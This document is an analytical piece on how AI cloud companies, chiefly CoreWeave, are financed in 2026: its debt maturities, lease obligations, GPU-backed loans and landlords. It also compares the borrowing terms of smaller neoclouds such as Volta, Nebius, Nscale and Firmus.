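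But some of the debt had paid for equipment that wasn't yet earning anything. CoreWeave reported $14.5 billion of capital spending in the third quarter, after bringing deliveries forward, but switched on only about 200 megawatts. At $28 million per megawatt, $14.5 billion would buy computing equipment for more than 500 megawatts. If the company reached its fourth-quarter revenue forecast and then stopped growing, repaying the debt would take a little over five years. Its reported third-quarter spending was also $5 billion more than the cash it paid out, presumably because some equipment arrived before the bill was due. If CoreWeave had to borrow that $5 billion too, repayment would take about six years.

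These estimates ignore tax and assume that rents hold up after the current contracts end, but they suggest that CoreWeave's existing business could repay its debt with very little left for shareholders, provided the equipment it has already ordered gets power and starts earning. In November the company raised its forecasts for revenue, profit and spending but kept its year-end target for running capacity at 1.85 gigawatts. Higher prices therefore explain the better forecast, and the risk of delay remains.

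### When the debt comes due

The first-quarter accounts that CoreWeave (2026) filed in May include a schedule of principal payments on the $25.1 billion it owed at the end of March.

| Year | Principal due |
|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | $6.1 billion |
| 2027 | $5.7 billion |
| 2028 | $3.8 billion |
| 2029 | $2.9 billion |
| 2030 | $2.3 billion |
| After 2030 | $4.4 billion |

Nearly half of the debt was due by the end of 2027. That is less alarming than it looks next to a bond yield of 18 percent, because those payments were mostly installments on GPU loans, which customers' rent is supposed to cover, and on credit from equipment makers. Almost none were on bonds, and none of the parent's senior notes fell due before June 2030. From 2030 on, almost all the debt due was the parent's: $2 billion of notes in June 2030, $1.75 billion in February 2031 and $2.6 billion of convertible notes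 in December 2031.

CoreWeave has since added a net total of about $22 billion in debt. The April notes added another $2.75 billion due in October 2031, and the June notes added $1.25 billion due in July 2032. The newer GPU loans increase the monthly installments due between late 2026 and 2031. At the end of June, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of debt due within twelve months and $5.5 billion of unrestricted cash.

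Over the next three years, CoreWeave therefore faces more risk from its GPU loans than from its bonds. A project could be unable to pay its loan installments if its buildings are finished late or it loses customers.

### Rent that doesn't count as debt

The debt figures exclude the rent CoreWeave owes on its buildings. At the end of June, it recorded $16.3 billion of operating lease liabilities, which is the present value of the rent it has promised on leases that have already begun. That was twice as much as six months earlier. These liabilities and the balance-sheet debt total $51.4 billion.

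A $16.3 billion lease liability spread over 14 years at an assumed 9 percent means rent of about $2.1 billion a year. That is close to CoreWeave's interest expense, which ran at an annual rate of $2.6 billion in the second quarter. The company counts rent as an operating cost, so the profit figures above already subtract it. But rent is as fixed as interest, and a lender who looks only at the $47.5 billion will underestimate the revenue CoreWeave needs each year to avoid defaulting on its debt or leases.

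Leases that haven't started don't appear on the balance sheet. In November 2025, Fortune put the scheduled payments on leases due to begin by 2028 at $34 billion. Some of those leases have since started, which is partly why the recorded liability doubled, so adding the $34 billion to the $16.3 billion would count some rent twice. The total commitment had probably still grown, since CoreWeave leases most of its sites and its contracted power passed 4.6 gigawatts in the third quarter, with only 1.7 running.

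CoreWeave is relying on its $132.5 billion backlog to meet these obligations. The backlog is nearly three times the debt, but it is revenue before costs, and CoreWeave earns it only if it delivers the service. Earning it all at the third quarter's rate would take nine years, and most of the company's long contracts last four or five. So roughly 45 percent of the backlog, and possibly more, must come from capacity that wasn't yet producing revenue in September and that CoreWeave still had to find the money to finish.

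### How high yields reach the accounts

The fall in CoreWeave's bond prices added nothing to the interest on its existing debt. The average cost of its debt may even have fallen during 2026. Contractual interest in the first quarter works out to about 8.3 percent a year of the average debt, compared with the 7.9 percent that management gave for the third. CoreWeave had added convertible notes, whose interest is low because buyers can exchange them for shares. (That becomes less attractive after the shares have lost 40 percent in a month.)

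High bond yields make growth more expensive because GPU lenders finance only part of the equipment, and the effect is larger for contracts with weaker customers. For a contract with Meta, lenders might provide 90 percent of the cost at about 7 percent interest. If the parent company raises the rest by selling bonds, an increase in its bond yield from 9.7 to 18 percent raises the average cost of financing the whole purchase from 7.3 to 8.1 percent. For customers with weaker credit, lenders might provide 70 percent at 11 percent interest, and the same increase in yield raises the average cost from 10.6 to 13.1 percent.

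In the one-megawatt example from the start, where a neocloud repays $28 million of equipment over five years, the Meta-backed megawatt would earn $1.3 million a year after loan payments instead of $1.4 million. The other megawatt would earn $0.3 million instead of $0.8 million, before staff and repairs. An 18 percent bond yield barely affects CoreWeave's business with Meta, but it removes most of the profit from customers who can't help it borrow cheaply, unless they pay higher prices or put up money themselves.

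### The plan to stop selling bonds

On November 10, Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, told analysts that, at prevailing yields, the parent company did not plan to sell more unsecured debt before 2028. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) adds that he expected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt over that period. The plan leaves room for the parent to take on secured debt, or to sell new notes if yields fall. It is still a large change, since the parent had sold $14.5 billion of senior and convertible notes in nine months.

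The statement reflects both CoreWeave's own choice and the limits of the market. The company could probably have sold some notes at 18 percent, but few GPU purchases would have justified the cost. Not issuing more notes also protects existing noteholders, since each new issue would have added claims on the same parent.

CoreWeave still planned to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026. It had paid $23.6 billion by the end of September, leaving roughly $13 billion to $15 billion, some of which would probably come due in early 2027. It expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months and was arranging a new GPU loan of about $4.3 billion. The total, about $13.3 billion, was just about enough to finish the year's investment without selling bonds.

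Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said that most of the money for 2027 would come from customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia, with only a "limited amount" from outside, according to Wheatley. That plan shifts some of CoreWeave's dependence from bond buyers to a few companies that already have a lot of influence over it.

### The new Meta-backed loan

Morgan Stanley and MUFG began selling the new GPU loan at the end of November. Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026) gives an initial margin of 3.25 percentage points over a benchmark rate, almost certainly SOFR, and a price of 98.5 to 99 cents on the dollar. The banks expected the loan to be rated investment grade, although all three large rating agencies rate CoreWeave as junk.

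The loan had not closed by November 30. The banks were still looking for lenders that day, and CoreWeave had not filed a notice like the ones it used to announce DDTL 4.0 and DDTL 5.0. The terms could still change, as they did in August during the sale of DDTL 5.5, when the margin rose by one percentage point.

The new loan's margin is one percentage point higher than that of the floating-rate part of DDTL 4.0, the earlier Meta-backed loan. The extra point would cost CoreWeave $43 million a year once it had drawn the whole loan, and the discount would add a one-time cost of $43 million to $65 million. The two loans cover different equipment, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that lenders wanted about one point more to lend against Meta-backed GPUs than they had in March. The yield on CoreWeave's unsecured notes rose by about eight points over a similar period, so lenders evidently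 still trusted Meta's contract much more than they trusted CoreWeave.

However, at a 90 percent advance rate, $4.3 billion would finance equipment for only about 170 megawatts. CoreWeave had 2.9 gigawatts under contract that weren't yet running, and equipping all of it would cost around $80 billion, less the cost of any equipment the company had already bought.

### Is the business sound?

Dina quotes an analyst who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" even after the November results. Much in the accounts supports this. Interest took the same share of revenue as a year earlier, while the adjusted operating margin had fallen from 15.9 percent to 10.4 percent. CoreWeave also had little equity to absorb losses. At the end of June, it had $5 billion of equity and property and equipment with a book value of $46.7 billion, so writing those assets down by 11 percent would have wiped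 out the equity. Such a write-down would not by itself stop CoreWeave from paying its lenders, but it would make new lenders harder to find.

CoreWeave replies that the costs of growth appear in its accounts before the benefits. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Agrawal said that a typical five-year contract is profitable over its life but that most of its cost comes at the start. Intrator added that new sites hurt its results less as the company grows. CoreWeave increased its running capacity by about half in the second quarter but by only 13 percent in the third, when its adjusted margin rose from 5 to 10 percent.

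That's what we'd expect if the company's argument were right, but prices rose at the same time. CoreWeave raised them about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter. It said its older Ampere and Hopper chips (Hopper includes the H100) cost customers 30 to 50 percent more than in the second quarter. These increases can't affect customers on fixed long contracts, so they must have had a large effect on the rest. Global Data Center Hub calls part of the quarter "scarcity pricing", which will end when supply catches up.

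The company's case also depends on new contracts being more profitable. Intrator said those signed in the second quarter should have contribution margins 5 to 10 percentage points higher than recent ones. If CoreWeave's overall adjusted operating margin eventually rose 10 points from its third-quarter level, it would reach about 20 percent, slightly less than the company needed to cover its interest. The fourth-quarter forecast implies a margin of 16 or 17 percent. CoreWeave is therefore moving toward break-even at a reasonable speed, but it needs prices to stay high until the new contracts account for most of its revenue.

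CoreWeave's shareholders have little protection, as the sceptics argue. But the company is right that a rising interest bill doesn't mean it is running out of cash. A shortage of GPUs helps it pay for its past borrowing. That would become much harder if new capacity arrived late, after prices had fallen.

### The landlords behind the buildings

Seven of 20 junk-rated bonds for AI data centers reportedly depended on rent from CoreWeave. An investor who bought all seven to spread the risk would have claims on different buildings but would still, in effect, depend on one tenant.

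Several of CoreWeave's landlords began as bitcoin miners or built data centers for them. They had land and large power connections, which CoreWeave needed, and little experience of borrowing billions of dollars. A long lease to CoreWeave gave them something to borrow against. Three of the largest listed ones have financed themselves in different ways:

| Landlord | Capacity leased to CoreWeave | Length of leases | Borrowing |
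|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital | 400 megawatts in North Dakota | About 15 years | $2.35 billion of notes due 2030, with a 9.25% coupon |
| Core Scientific | About 590 megawatts at several sites | About 12 years | Includes a one-year bridge loan |
| Galaxy Digital | About 526 megawatts in Texas | About 15 years | $1.4 billion construction loan for the first phase |

Applied Digital sold its notes in November 2025 at 97 cents on the dollar, so buyers earned about 10 percent a year. The money was for two buildings with 250 megawatts of capacity, which CoreWeave had agreed to rent for about $7 billion over 15 years, an average of $467 million a year. Interest on the notes is $217 million a year, a little under half of that. Applied Digital has other costs too, but it could absorb a short delay in CoreWeave's rent or a modest overspend and still pay the interest.

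The weak point is 2030, when the notes come due. About ten years of rent will remain, and Applied Digital will presumably want to borrow against it again. New lenders will ask whether CoreWeave can pay until 2040. At 15 percent interest, the same $2.35 billion would cost $353 million a year, or three-quarters of the rent. At 18 percent, it would cost $423 million, or nearly all of it. The rent doesn't rise with the landlord's interest costs, so if investors came to doubt CoreWeave, Applied Digital could get into trouble even while CoreWeave paid its rent on time.

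CoreWeave's own notes start to mature in June 2030. If lenders were still wary then, CoreWeave and the landlord would be looking for money from many of the same investors at about the same time.

### Core Scientific's bridge loan

Core Scientific has to refinance before 2030 because it borrowed through a one-year bridge loan. A bridge loan is temporary borrowing that a company expects to replace with a longer loan or a bond, usually after a building is further along or the market has improved. A one-year loan is useful if bond yields look unusually high, because the company avoids fixing a high rate for five years or more, but it has to find new money within twelve months.

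Core Scientific is therefore betting that lenders will view data centers, and CoreWeave, more favorably within a year. If they do, the bridge loan will have saved it a lot of interest. Otherwise, Core Scientific will have to pay the higher rate anyway, sell shares or assets, or persuade the bridge lenders to wait for repayment. An increase of five percentage points would add $50 million a year in interest for each $1 billion it refinances.

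CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in shares for Core Scientific in July 2025 and said the purchase would remove more than $10 billion of future rent. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer that October, many because they thought the price was too low. The company remained dependent on CoreWeave as a tenant, and a year later it could have to refinance well before CoreWeave did.

### If CoreWeave stopped paying rent

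If CoreWeave went bankrupt, the effect on each landlord would depend heavily on what was in the building. Under US law, a bankrupt tenant can either keep a lease and pay the full rent or reject the lease. CoreWeave would want to keep the lease on a building full of GPUs that Meta was paying to use. Its GPU lenders would want the same, and a project pays its rent before it pays their interest. The landlord of a busy data center may therefore be safer than CoreWeave's noteholders, and in some ways safer than the GPU lenders.

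The landlord of an unfinished building has much less protection. No customer is paying for GPUs there, so CoreWeave would have good reason to reject the lease. Bankruptcy law limits the landlord's claim to one year's rent or the rent for 15 percent of the remaining term, whichever is greater, with a maximum of three years. With 14 years left, that is about 2.1 years of rent. For Applied Digital's two buildings, the claim would be about $980 million. Because it is unsecured, the landlord might recover only 20 to 40 percent of it, or $200 million to $390 million, compared with the $2.35 billion owed on the notes.

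The landlord would have to recover the rest by finding another tenant. In late 2026, this might have been quite easy, because buildings with power were scarce and CoreWeave described its near-term capacity as effectively sold out. Landlords might even find a tenant with better credit if CoreWeave failed because it couldn't refinance, but if it failed because demand for AI computing had collapsed, they would be competing with each other to fill similar buildings.

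Landlords can ask for a deposit, usually a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the tenant doesn't. CoreWeave had $314 million in letters of credit outstanding in March, mostly for its leases. That would cover about two months of rent, which was perhaps $2 billion a year by mid-2026.

One landlord also owes CoreWeave money. According to its accounts, CoreWeave agreed to lend up to $305 million at 13 percent interest to an unnamed company that is building a data center of up to 78 megawatts, and had lent nearly all of it by March. CoreWeave in turn owes the company $491 million over the coming years for the site's infrastructure. If CoreWeave stopped paying, the landlord would struggle to repay its loan, and each would have a claim against the other.

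A landlord's financing problems can also hurt CoreWeave. If a landlord can't borrow enough to finish a building, it delivers the building late or not at all. Until the building is ready, CoreWeave can't install the GPUs, draw on the loan for them or collect the customer's payments. CoreWeave's plan to stop selling bonds doesn't remove this risk, because much of the construction needed for its backlog depends on other companies being able to sell bonds.

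## What terms did smaller neoclouds face?

Volta Infrastructure Holdings, a much younger neocloud than CoreWeave, was trying to borrow $5 billion in the week that CoreWeave's bonds collapsed. Two former executives of the infrastructure investor Brookfield founded Volta at the start of 2026. By August, it had raised $300 million from shareholders at a $2.4 billion valuation, according to *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta’s AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026). Volta had a large customer and a site, but no record of running data centers.

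### Volta's customer and its lease

Volta leases the site, in Tydal in central Norway, from the bitcoin miner Bitdeer. The site has 121 megawatts for computing, or 133 megawatts in a figure that probably includes cooling. Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026) reported that the company behind the site described the customer only as a leading American AI laboratory. Other reports named Anthropic, but 中财网's *AI新贵Volta仅7月估值24亿 获100亿美元大单* (2026) notes that neither Volta nor Anthropic commented.

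The customer agreed to pay $10 billion over six years, or about $1.67 billion a year. That is $12.5 million a year for each of the 133 megawatts, slightly more than most neoclouds earn.

Volta's lease lasts much longer than its customer's contract. Volta will pay Bitdeer roughly $4.7 billion over 16 years, an average of $294 million a year, and can't leave before year ten. If the customer doesn't renew after six years, Volta will still owe about $1.2 billion in rent for the next four. Stanciuc thinks any lender would ask about this first.

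The gap is a smaller risk than it looks, because rent is a small part of the site's revenue. If electricity costs $1 million per megawatt, Volta would need about $425 million a year for the building and power, a quarter of what its first customer pays. Six-year-old GPUs might earn that much, but a cautious lender could reasonably assume they would earn nothing.

Some investors also dislike remote sites like Tydal, which has cheap hydropower but is a small municipality far from any big city. 金融界 reports that the investment firm KKR was avoiding data centers in remote places because they would be hard to repurpose after the lease ended.

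### What the banks promised

李 writes in *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？* that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs divided the $5.01 billion into two six-year loans. They underwrote a $1.3 billion loan that backs the lease. They promised only their "best efforts" on the other $3.71 billion, which would pay for about 36,000 Nvidia GPUs.

When banks underwrite a loan, they promise the borrower the money and then look for investors to take over the loan. If too few investors want it, the banks have to lend the money themselves or sell the loan at a loss. In a best-efforts sale, the banks look for investors but don't promise the borrower the money. If investors had offered $2.5 billion for Volta's GPU loan, the company would have been $1.2 billion short. It would have had to offer better terms, find other money or buy fewer GPUs, possibly too few to serve its customer.

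The banks had good reason to be careful in October. If they had underwritten the GPU loan expecting to sell it at 97.5 cents on the dollar, and investors had been willing to pay only 94, they would have lost $130 million, probably more than they could earn in fees.

Lenders could commit to the $1.3 billion loan much more easily because the money stays in a bank account. It secures a letter of credit covering Volta's rent, so the lenders lose money only if Bitdeer draws on the letter. The $3.71 billion goes to Nvidia and other suppliers, leaving the lenders with a claim on chips and a contract.

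Yet both loans had the same range of interest rates and prices. A loan that is backed largely by cash and yields more than 11 percent should be fairly easy to sell, which is probably another reason the banks were willing to underwrite it.

If the customer left after six years, the rent from then until year ten would come to $1.2 billion, which would use up most of the $1.3 billion. The two figures may be close by coincidence. But the loan also falls due after six years, and Bitdeer will presumably still want a letter of credit then. Volta would have to put up its own cash or persuade someone else to guarantee four more years of rent for a site that might have no customer.

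### From 6.25 points to 11.75 percent

Both loans carried a margin of 6.25 to 6.50 percentage points over SOFR. Investors could buy them at 97 to 98 cents on the dollar, a discount that adds to their return.

Bankers usually spread the discount over four years to express it as a yearly rate, even if the loan lasts longer, because borrowers often repay early. The published yields of 11.21 and 11.75 percent fit this method if the base rate was about 4.5 percent:

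| | Cheapest terms | Most expensive terms |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate implied by the published yield | 4.46% | 4.50% |
| Margin | 6.25% | 6.50% |
| Discount, spread over four years | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50% | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75% |
| Yield | 11.21% | 11.75% |

Spreading the discount over four years, as is the convention, could understate the cost of the GPU loan. If Volta repaid it in equal installments over six years, the average dollar would be outstanding for about three years. The discount would add 0.67 to 1 percentage point a year, bringing the yield to 11.4 to 12 percent. At 97 to 98 cents on the dollar, Volta would receive $74 million to $111 million less than the principal it had to repay.

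CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5 loan, sold during the summer, yielded about 10.44 percent. So Volta had to offer roughly one percentage point more than CoreWeave, which was having trouble with its own bonds.

Including the discounts, Volta's lenders would earn about 3.4 points more a year than lenders on the Meta-backed loan that CoreWeave's banks marketed in late November. 李 cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that lenders to risky companies will recover about 56 cents on the dollar after a default in 2027, a loss of 44 cents. At that loss rate, the extra 3.4 points would offset an additional default risk of about 8 percent a year. The lenders probably estimated a lower additional risk, because some of the extra return must also compensate them for holding an unrated loan that is hard to sell. The difference is still large for two loans that each rely on a big AI company's contract.

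### Could Volta afford the loan?

The customer's payments would cover the cost, according to the estimate below. It assumes that the site opens on time, that Volta repays the GPU loan in equal monthly payments over six years at 10.9 percent, and that the $1.3 billion in the bank earns the base rate. It leaves out staff, repairs and tax.

| | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Customer's payments | 1,667 |
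| Rent | −294 |
| Electricity, at $1 million per megawatt | −133 |
| Payments on the GPU loan | −846 |
| Interest on the lease loan, minus interest earned on the cash | −83 |
| Left over | 311 |

Income after rent and electricity would be 1.3 times the cost of the two loans, which is close to the 1.35 that CoreWeave's lenders require on its GPU loans for customers below investment grade. A 7 percent rate on the GPU loan would save Volta almost $90 million a year, about 5 percent of its revenue. The high rate therefore makes the project much less profitable but shouldn't make it fail.

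A late opening would be more dangerous. If Volta had borrowed the full $3.71 billion and the site opened six months late, the interest on the GPU loan would be about $200 million, two-thirds of what shareholders had put in by August. The lenders could reduce that interest by paying out the loan only as GPUs are installed, as CoreWeave's lenders do, but then Volta would need other money to pay suppliers.

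Volta also seems to have asked lenders to finance nearly all the equipment. At the earlier estimate of $28 million per megawatt, equipment for 133 megawatts would cost $3.7 billion, the same as the GPU loan. The new Vera Rubin systems may well cost more, so the loan may not cover the full cost. But the financed share was probably well above the 70 percent that lenders would finance on DDTL 5.5, which helps explain the yield.

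### The rating provision, and whether the loan closed

Neither loan had a credit rating. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) report in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that the deal included a credit-rating provision. They see the provision and the high interest rate as signs that lenders were nervous. Such a provision in a loan like this might require the borrower to get a rating by a certain date, or raise the interest rate if the rating is poor. Either would protect lenders who had to decide before a rating agency had examined the project. It would also help lenders that find unrated debt awkward to hold, such as many insurers and loan funds.

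Investors had until 5 p.m. on October 14, one of CoreWeave's worst days, to commit money to the GPU loan. Two weeks later, 金融界 reported that the banks had to offer a bigger discount and more interest, which took the yield above 11 percent. This may be a description of the terms 李 had already reported on October 13 rather than a second increase.

By early December, neither Volta nor its banks appear to have announced the loan's closing, final size or price. Bitdeer still listed the Tydal lease among its achievements on November 10, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026), so the project was evidently still active. But the lease isn't good evidence about the GPU loan, because a lease can be valid before the tenant has paid for its chips.

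Volta might also have had other funding. In August it announced a $5 billion program with the Spanish asset manager Azora, and Stanciuc points out that nobody had explained whether this was the same $5 billion. If it wasn't, Volta might have managed with a smaller loan. The public record therefore shows what lenders wanted to charge Volta in mid-October, but not how many lent at that price.

### Nebius's one-year loan

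Nebius signed a $3.5 billion loan with Citi on October 17, three days after Volta's deadline. *Bridge Facility, Explained* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms from the company's filings. The margin over SOFR starts at 2.75 percentage points and rises by a quarter of a point every 90 days until it reaches 3.50. Nebius must repay the loan by October 16, 2027, and can repay early without a penalty.

If Nebius borrowed the whole amount for the whole period, the margin would average 3.1 points. With a base rate of 4.5 percent, the interest would be about $267 million, or 7.6 percent, before fees. Nebius hadn't disclosed how much it had drawn.

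The rising margin gives Nebius only a weak incentive to repay early, since the full increase from 2.75 to 3.50 points costs $26 million a year on $3.5 billion. The loan's deadline puts more pressure on the company. Core Scientific, one of CoreWeave's landlords, pays more for a similar 364-day loan, with a margin that starts at 3.50 points and rises to 4.75.

Nebius paid less than half of Volta's margin, partly because Citi has a claim on nearly everything owned by the Dutch parent company and two of its subsidiaries, rather than on a single unfinished site. Citi should also be repaid within a year. Nebius already had a large business, with second-quarter revenue of $582 million, more than five times as much as a year earlier, according to Webull.

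But lenders on a new long-term loan would want first claim on some of the GPUs and contracts covered by Citi's broad claim, so Nebius would probably have to repay Citi, or get its agreement, before pledging them again.

Nebius had already borrowed long-term in July, when it took out a loan of about $775 million at 2.50 percentage points over SOFR until October 2030. Nebius (2026) said that GPUs already in use and a contract with an investment-grade customer backed the loan, and that it could use the same structure for more than $40 billion of other customer commitments. It probably didn't do so in October because most of the necessary GPUs weren't running yet. The bridge loan pays for them in the meantime, and Nebius can look for long-term lenders once the GPUs earn money.

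Nebius said Citi's rates were attractive, but its shares fell 7.3 percent on the day of the announcement, according to Morningstar's *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026). Shareholders may have worried about why Nebius needed a one-year loan, especially as it had just shelved a bond sale. On the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that demand for neoclouds was enormous but that they lacked working capital, according to 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)获花旗35亿美元贷款 黄仁勋口中的AI云扩产“钱荒”迎来转机* (2026). Huang sells the chips that this capital would buy, so he isn't a neutral judge of demand, but the shortage he described fits Nebius quite well.

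### Nebius's need for more money

In March, Nebius said it planned to fund 60 percent of its growth with customer prepayments, largely from Microsoft and Meta, and the other 40 percent with shares and debt (Sterling, *Nebius says "well-funded" for AI race after closing $4.3 billion debt raise*). By August it expected to invest $20 billion to $25 billion in 2026, and 40 percent of that would be $8 billion to $10 billion.

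Before October it had raised about $7.1 billion of this: $4.3 billion from convertible notes, $2 billion from Nvidia and the $775 million loan. The Citi loan brings the total to $10.6 billion, slightly more than the plan requires.

The prepayments may be falling short, though. EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Access to $3.5 Billion Citi Financing Facility* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of Nebius's second-quarter deals included them, and that they covered 50 to 60 percent of the related investment. If the deals with and without prepayments were of similar size, customers were prepaying only about 40 percent of the total investment. Nebius would then need $12 billion to $15 billion from other sources to meet a budget of $20 billion to $25 billion. One quarter's contracts don't determine a whole year's cash, since money from older deals was still coming in. But if new deals continued at this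 rate of prepayment, Nebius would have to raise several billion dollars more each year than it planned in March, as well as replace the Citi loan.

Nebius can therefore borrow more cheaply than Volta, but it has put off the harder task of finding long-term lenders. Its November shareholder letter listed more prepayments, loans against its GPUs, company debt and new shares as ways to raise the money. None of these was yet a signed replacement for Citi's loan.

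### Share sales that went badly

Selling shares got harder at the same time as selling bonds. In October, 金融界 reported setbacks to actual or planned share sales by three AI infrastructure companies, Firmus, Elice and Nscale.

Firmus rents out GPUs in Melbourne and Singapore, with customers including Meta and OpenAI, and plans to open sites in Tasmania, Indonesia and Malaysia. 李 reported weak demand for its shares on October 8, and the company withdrew the share sale that month. The timing was bad because up to $550 million of advance payments for chips fall due by December, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). The chips are for a site on the Indonesian island of Batam.

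Burns reported in the week of October 19 that a Korean neocloud's share sale had gone badly. The company was almost certainly Elice, which is South Korean. The price of CoreWeave's debt fell again at the same time, so investors may have been reacting to the whole sector more than to Elice itself.

Nscale, based in London, had been more successful at borrowing. In July it arranged a $900 million revolving credit facility with 12 banks, which lets it borrow, repay and borrow again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out*). At the end of August, it closed about $3 billion of financing for sites in Texas and North Carolina, with investment-grade ratings for both (Nscale, 2026). These loans came before the October sell-off, so they don't show what Nscale would have paid afterward.

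Nscale had signed customer contracts worth $103.4 billion, but only about $2.6 billion of that was for capacity already running. The rest depends on data centers that Nscale still has to finish and pay for. A lender can wait until a site is ready before releasing money, while shareholders take on the risk that the sites will never be ready. This may be why banks were more willing than shareholders to support the company.

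### Why a failed share sale hurts borrowing

If lenders finance 70 percent of the equipment, a neocloud with $300 million from shareholders can borrow $700 million and buy $1 billion of GPUs. With only $200 million from shareholders, it can borrow $467 million and buy $667 million of GPUs. If it raises $100 million less from shareholders, it can therefore borrow $233 million less, even if lenders are just as willing to lend.

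Timing makes this worse for a company like Firmus. A loan that pays out only once the GPUs are in place can't cover the deposit a supplier requires, so that money usually has to come from shareholders, customers or a more expensive short-term loan. Firmus has strong customers, but a contract with Meta won't provide cash in December unless Meta pays in advance or a lender accepts the contract as security.

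The share price can also determine whether a company has to repay debt in cash. In October, Nebius agreed to exchange $800 million of older convertible notes for about 15.8 million shares, or one share for about every $51 of debt, subject to some conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Citi Credit Access While Convertible Notes Preserve Dilution Risk* (2026). Nebius's shares closed at $158.89 on the day it announced the Citi loan. At that price, the new shares would have been worth $2.5 billion, which noteholders would prefer to $800 million in cash. If the share price had been $40, they would have wanted cash, and Nebius would have needed another $800 million.

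Nebius's shares have risen, but not enough to make all its convertible notes worth exchanging for stock. Buyers of the notes due in 2033 can exchange them at about $223 per share, well above October's price. They accepted interest of only 2.63 percent a year because they hoped the shares would rise that far. If investors lose enthusiasm for neocloud shares, they won't lend on such terms again.

Some loan agreements tie borrowing to the company's market value. Core Scientific can draw the last $200 million of its bridge loan only if its market value is at least $3 billion, Cape Fear Advisors reports. Any money it raises from new shares must go to repaying the loan first. A fall in the share price could therefore remove two sources of cash at once, even if nothing had changed at the company's data centers.

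### ZanKore, and lending without a customer

In September, banks underwrote a $3.1 billion loan for ZanKore in Indonesia. They missed their October target for selling it to other lenders, but the delay was mainly the banks' problem because their underwriting commitment didn't depend on finding buyers. ZanKore still had other conditions to meet, and on December 5 Cape Fear Advisors counted the loan among those that hadn't closed or paid out.

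One condition is that Nvidia support the project with a contract for capacity that ZanKore can't sell to anyone else, but the two companies hadn't agreed the final terms. Until they do, lenders can't know how much income they can rely on if customers don't appear. Without such a contract, a company with $3.1 billion of GPUs would depend on market rents from the first day.

ZanKore's experience helps explain why JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs didn't want to underwrite Volta's GPUs, although they decided before anyone knew the outcome in Indonesia. Volta was arguably a better risk because it had a customer signed for six years. If the market closed, ZanKore's banks could be left holding its loan, whereas Volta might not get a loan at all.

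Loans to Fermi, a power developer, give a rough idea of what lenders charge when a project has no firm customer. Fermi is building a campus in Texas, for which it has only a nonbinding letter of intent from a tenant. Cape Fear Advisors puts the effective interest rate on Fermi's turbine and equipment loans at 12.3 to 16.9 percent. Turbines are easier to move and resell than a finished data center, and they don't become outdated as quickly as GPUs. A GPU loan without a customer could therefore cost even more, if lenders offered one at all.

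Fermi's difficulties also affect TensorWave, a neocloud that uses only AMD's chips. TensorWave planned to rent space on the campus under what Second Order by TKN described as a $6.5 billion lease, relying on AMD's credit. At the end of October, there was no money to build the data hall. AMD's support may reassure a lender that the rent will eventually be paid, but TensorWave can't rent out GPUs there until the hall is built.

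### The firms compared

The table includes only the debts and terms that companies or news reports have disclosed, so the amounts are not complete totals. A dash doesn't mean a company has no debt.

| Company | Known earlier debt | Latest financing | Cost | Main customer | Next funding need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | — | $5.01 billion in two loans, marketed in October | 11.2% to 11.75% yield | Anthropic, according to reports | $3.71 billion for GPUs, if the loan hasn't closed |
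| Nebius | $4.3 billion of convertible notes and a $775 million loan, both from 2026 | $3.5 billion bridge loan, October | SOFR + 2.75 points, rising to 3.50 | Microsoft and Meta | Replacing the bridge loan by October 16, 2027 |
| Nscale | $900 million revolving credit | About $3 billion for two sites, August | Investment-grade ratings; rate undisclosed | — | Finishing the sites behind most of its $103.4 billion in contracts |
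| Firmus | — | Withdrew a share sale, October | — | Meta and OpenAI, among others | Up to $550 million for chips by December |
| Elice | — | Share sale that went badly, October | — | — | — |
| ZanKore | — | $3.1 billion loan, underwritten in September | — | Nvidia might take unsold capacity | Completing the loan |
| Aolani Cloud | — | Still waiting for financing in December | — | — | Meeting a condition of the financing |

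Nebius, Nscale, Volta and Firmus all have strong customers, or loans that imply they do, but only Nebius and Nscale had borrowed against contracts by the end of the summer. Volta was trying to do so in the worst week of October, and Firmus first needed cash for chips. A good customer seems to help a neocloud most once its chips are running, or at least once it has found the money to buy them.

Radar Digital's *AI infrastructure* (2026) warns against comparing Nebius's loan rates directly with the yields on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. The loans in the table aren't directly comparable either. Citi charged Nebius 2.75 points for a one-year loan with a claim on almost the whole company, while Volta's lenders would wait up to six years for repayment and depend on one site. Some of the difference in price therefore reflects the loans' terms rather than the quality of the companies.

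ZanKore is the clearest case of a company with capacity it may not be able to sell. Elice and Aolani have disclosed too little about their borrowing to be placed in either group. A list of unfinished financings shows that Aolani was still waiting on December 5, but it could have been waiting for an ordinary permit or contract rather than for lenders to change their minds.

### Smaller still

Some much smaller neoclouds publish sales figures but few loan terms. QumulusAI billed $6.7 million in the June quarter and later reported $523.4 million of signed contracts. At that rate, the contracts would take almost 20 years to earn, so the company has to get many more GPUs running. ChronoScale billed $41.5 million in the quarter to the end of August, but delivering the service cost $45.6 million, so it was losing money even before interest and a cheaper loan alone would not fix that.

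Others need less debt. Runpod, which earns about $325 million a year, rents out GPUs by the second in its partners' data centers. Lightning AI says it bought its GPUs outright. Higher interest rates may still hurt them, for example if Runpod's partners borrow to buy the machines, but neither faces a large loan sale like Volta's.

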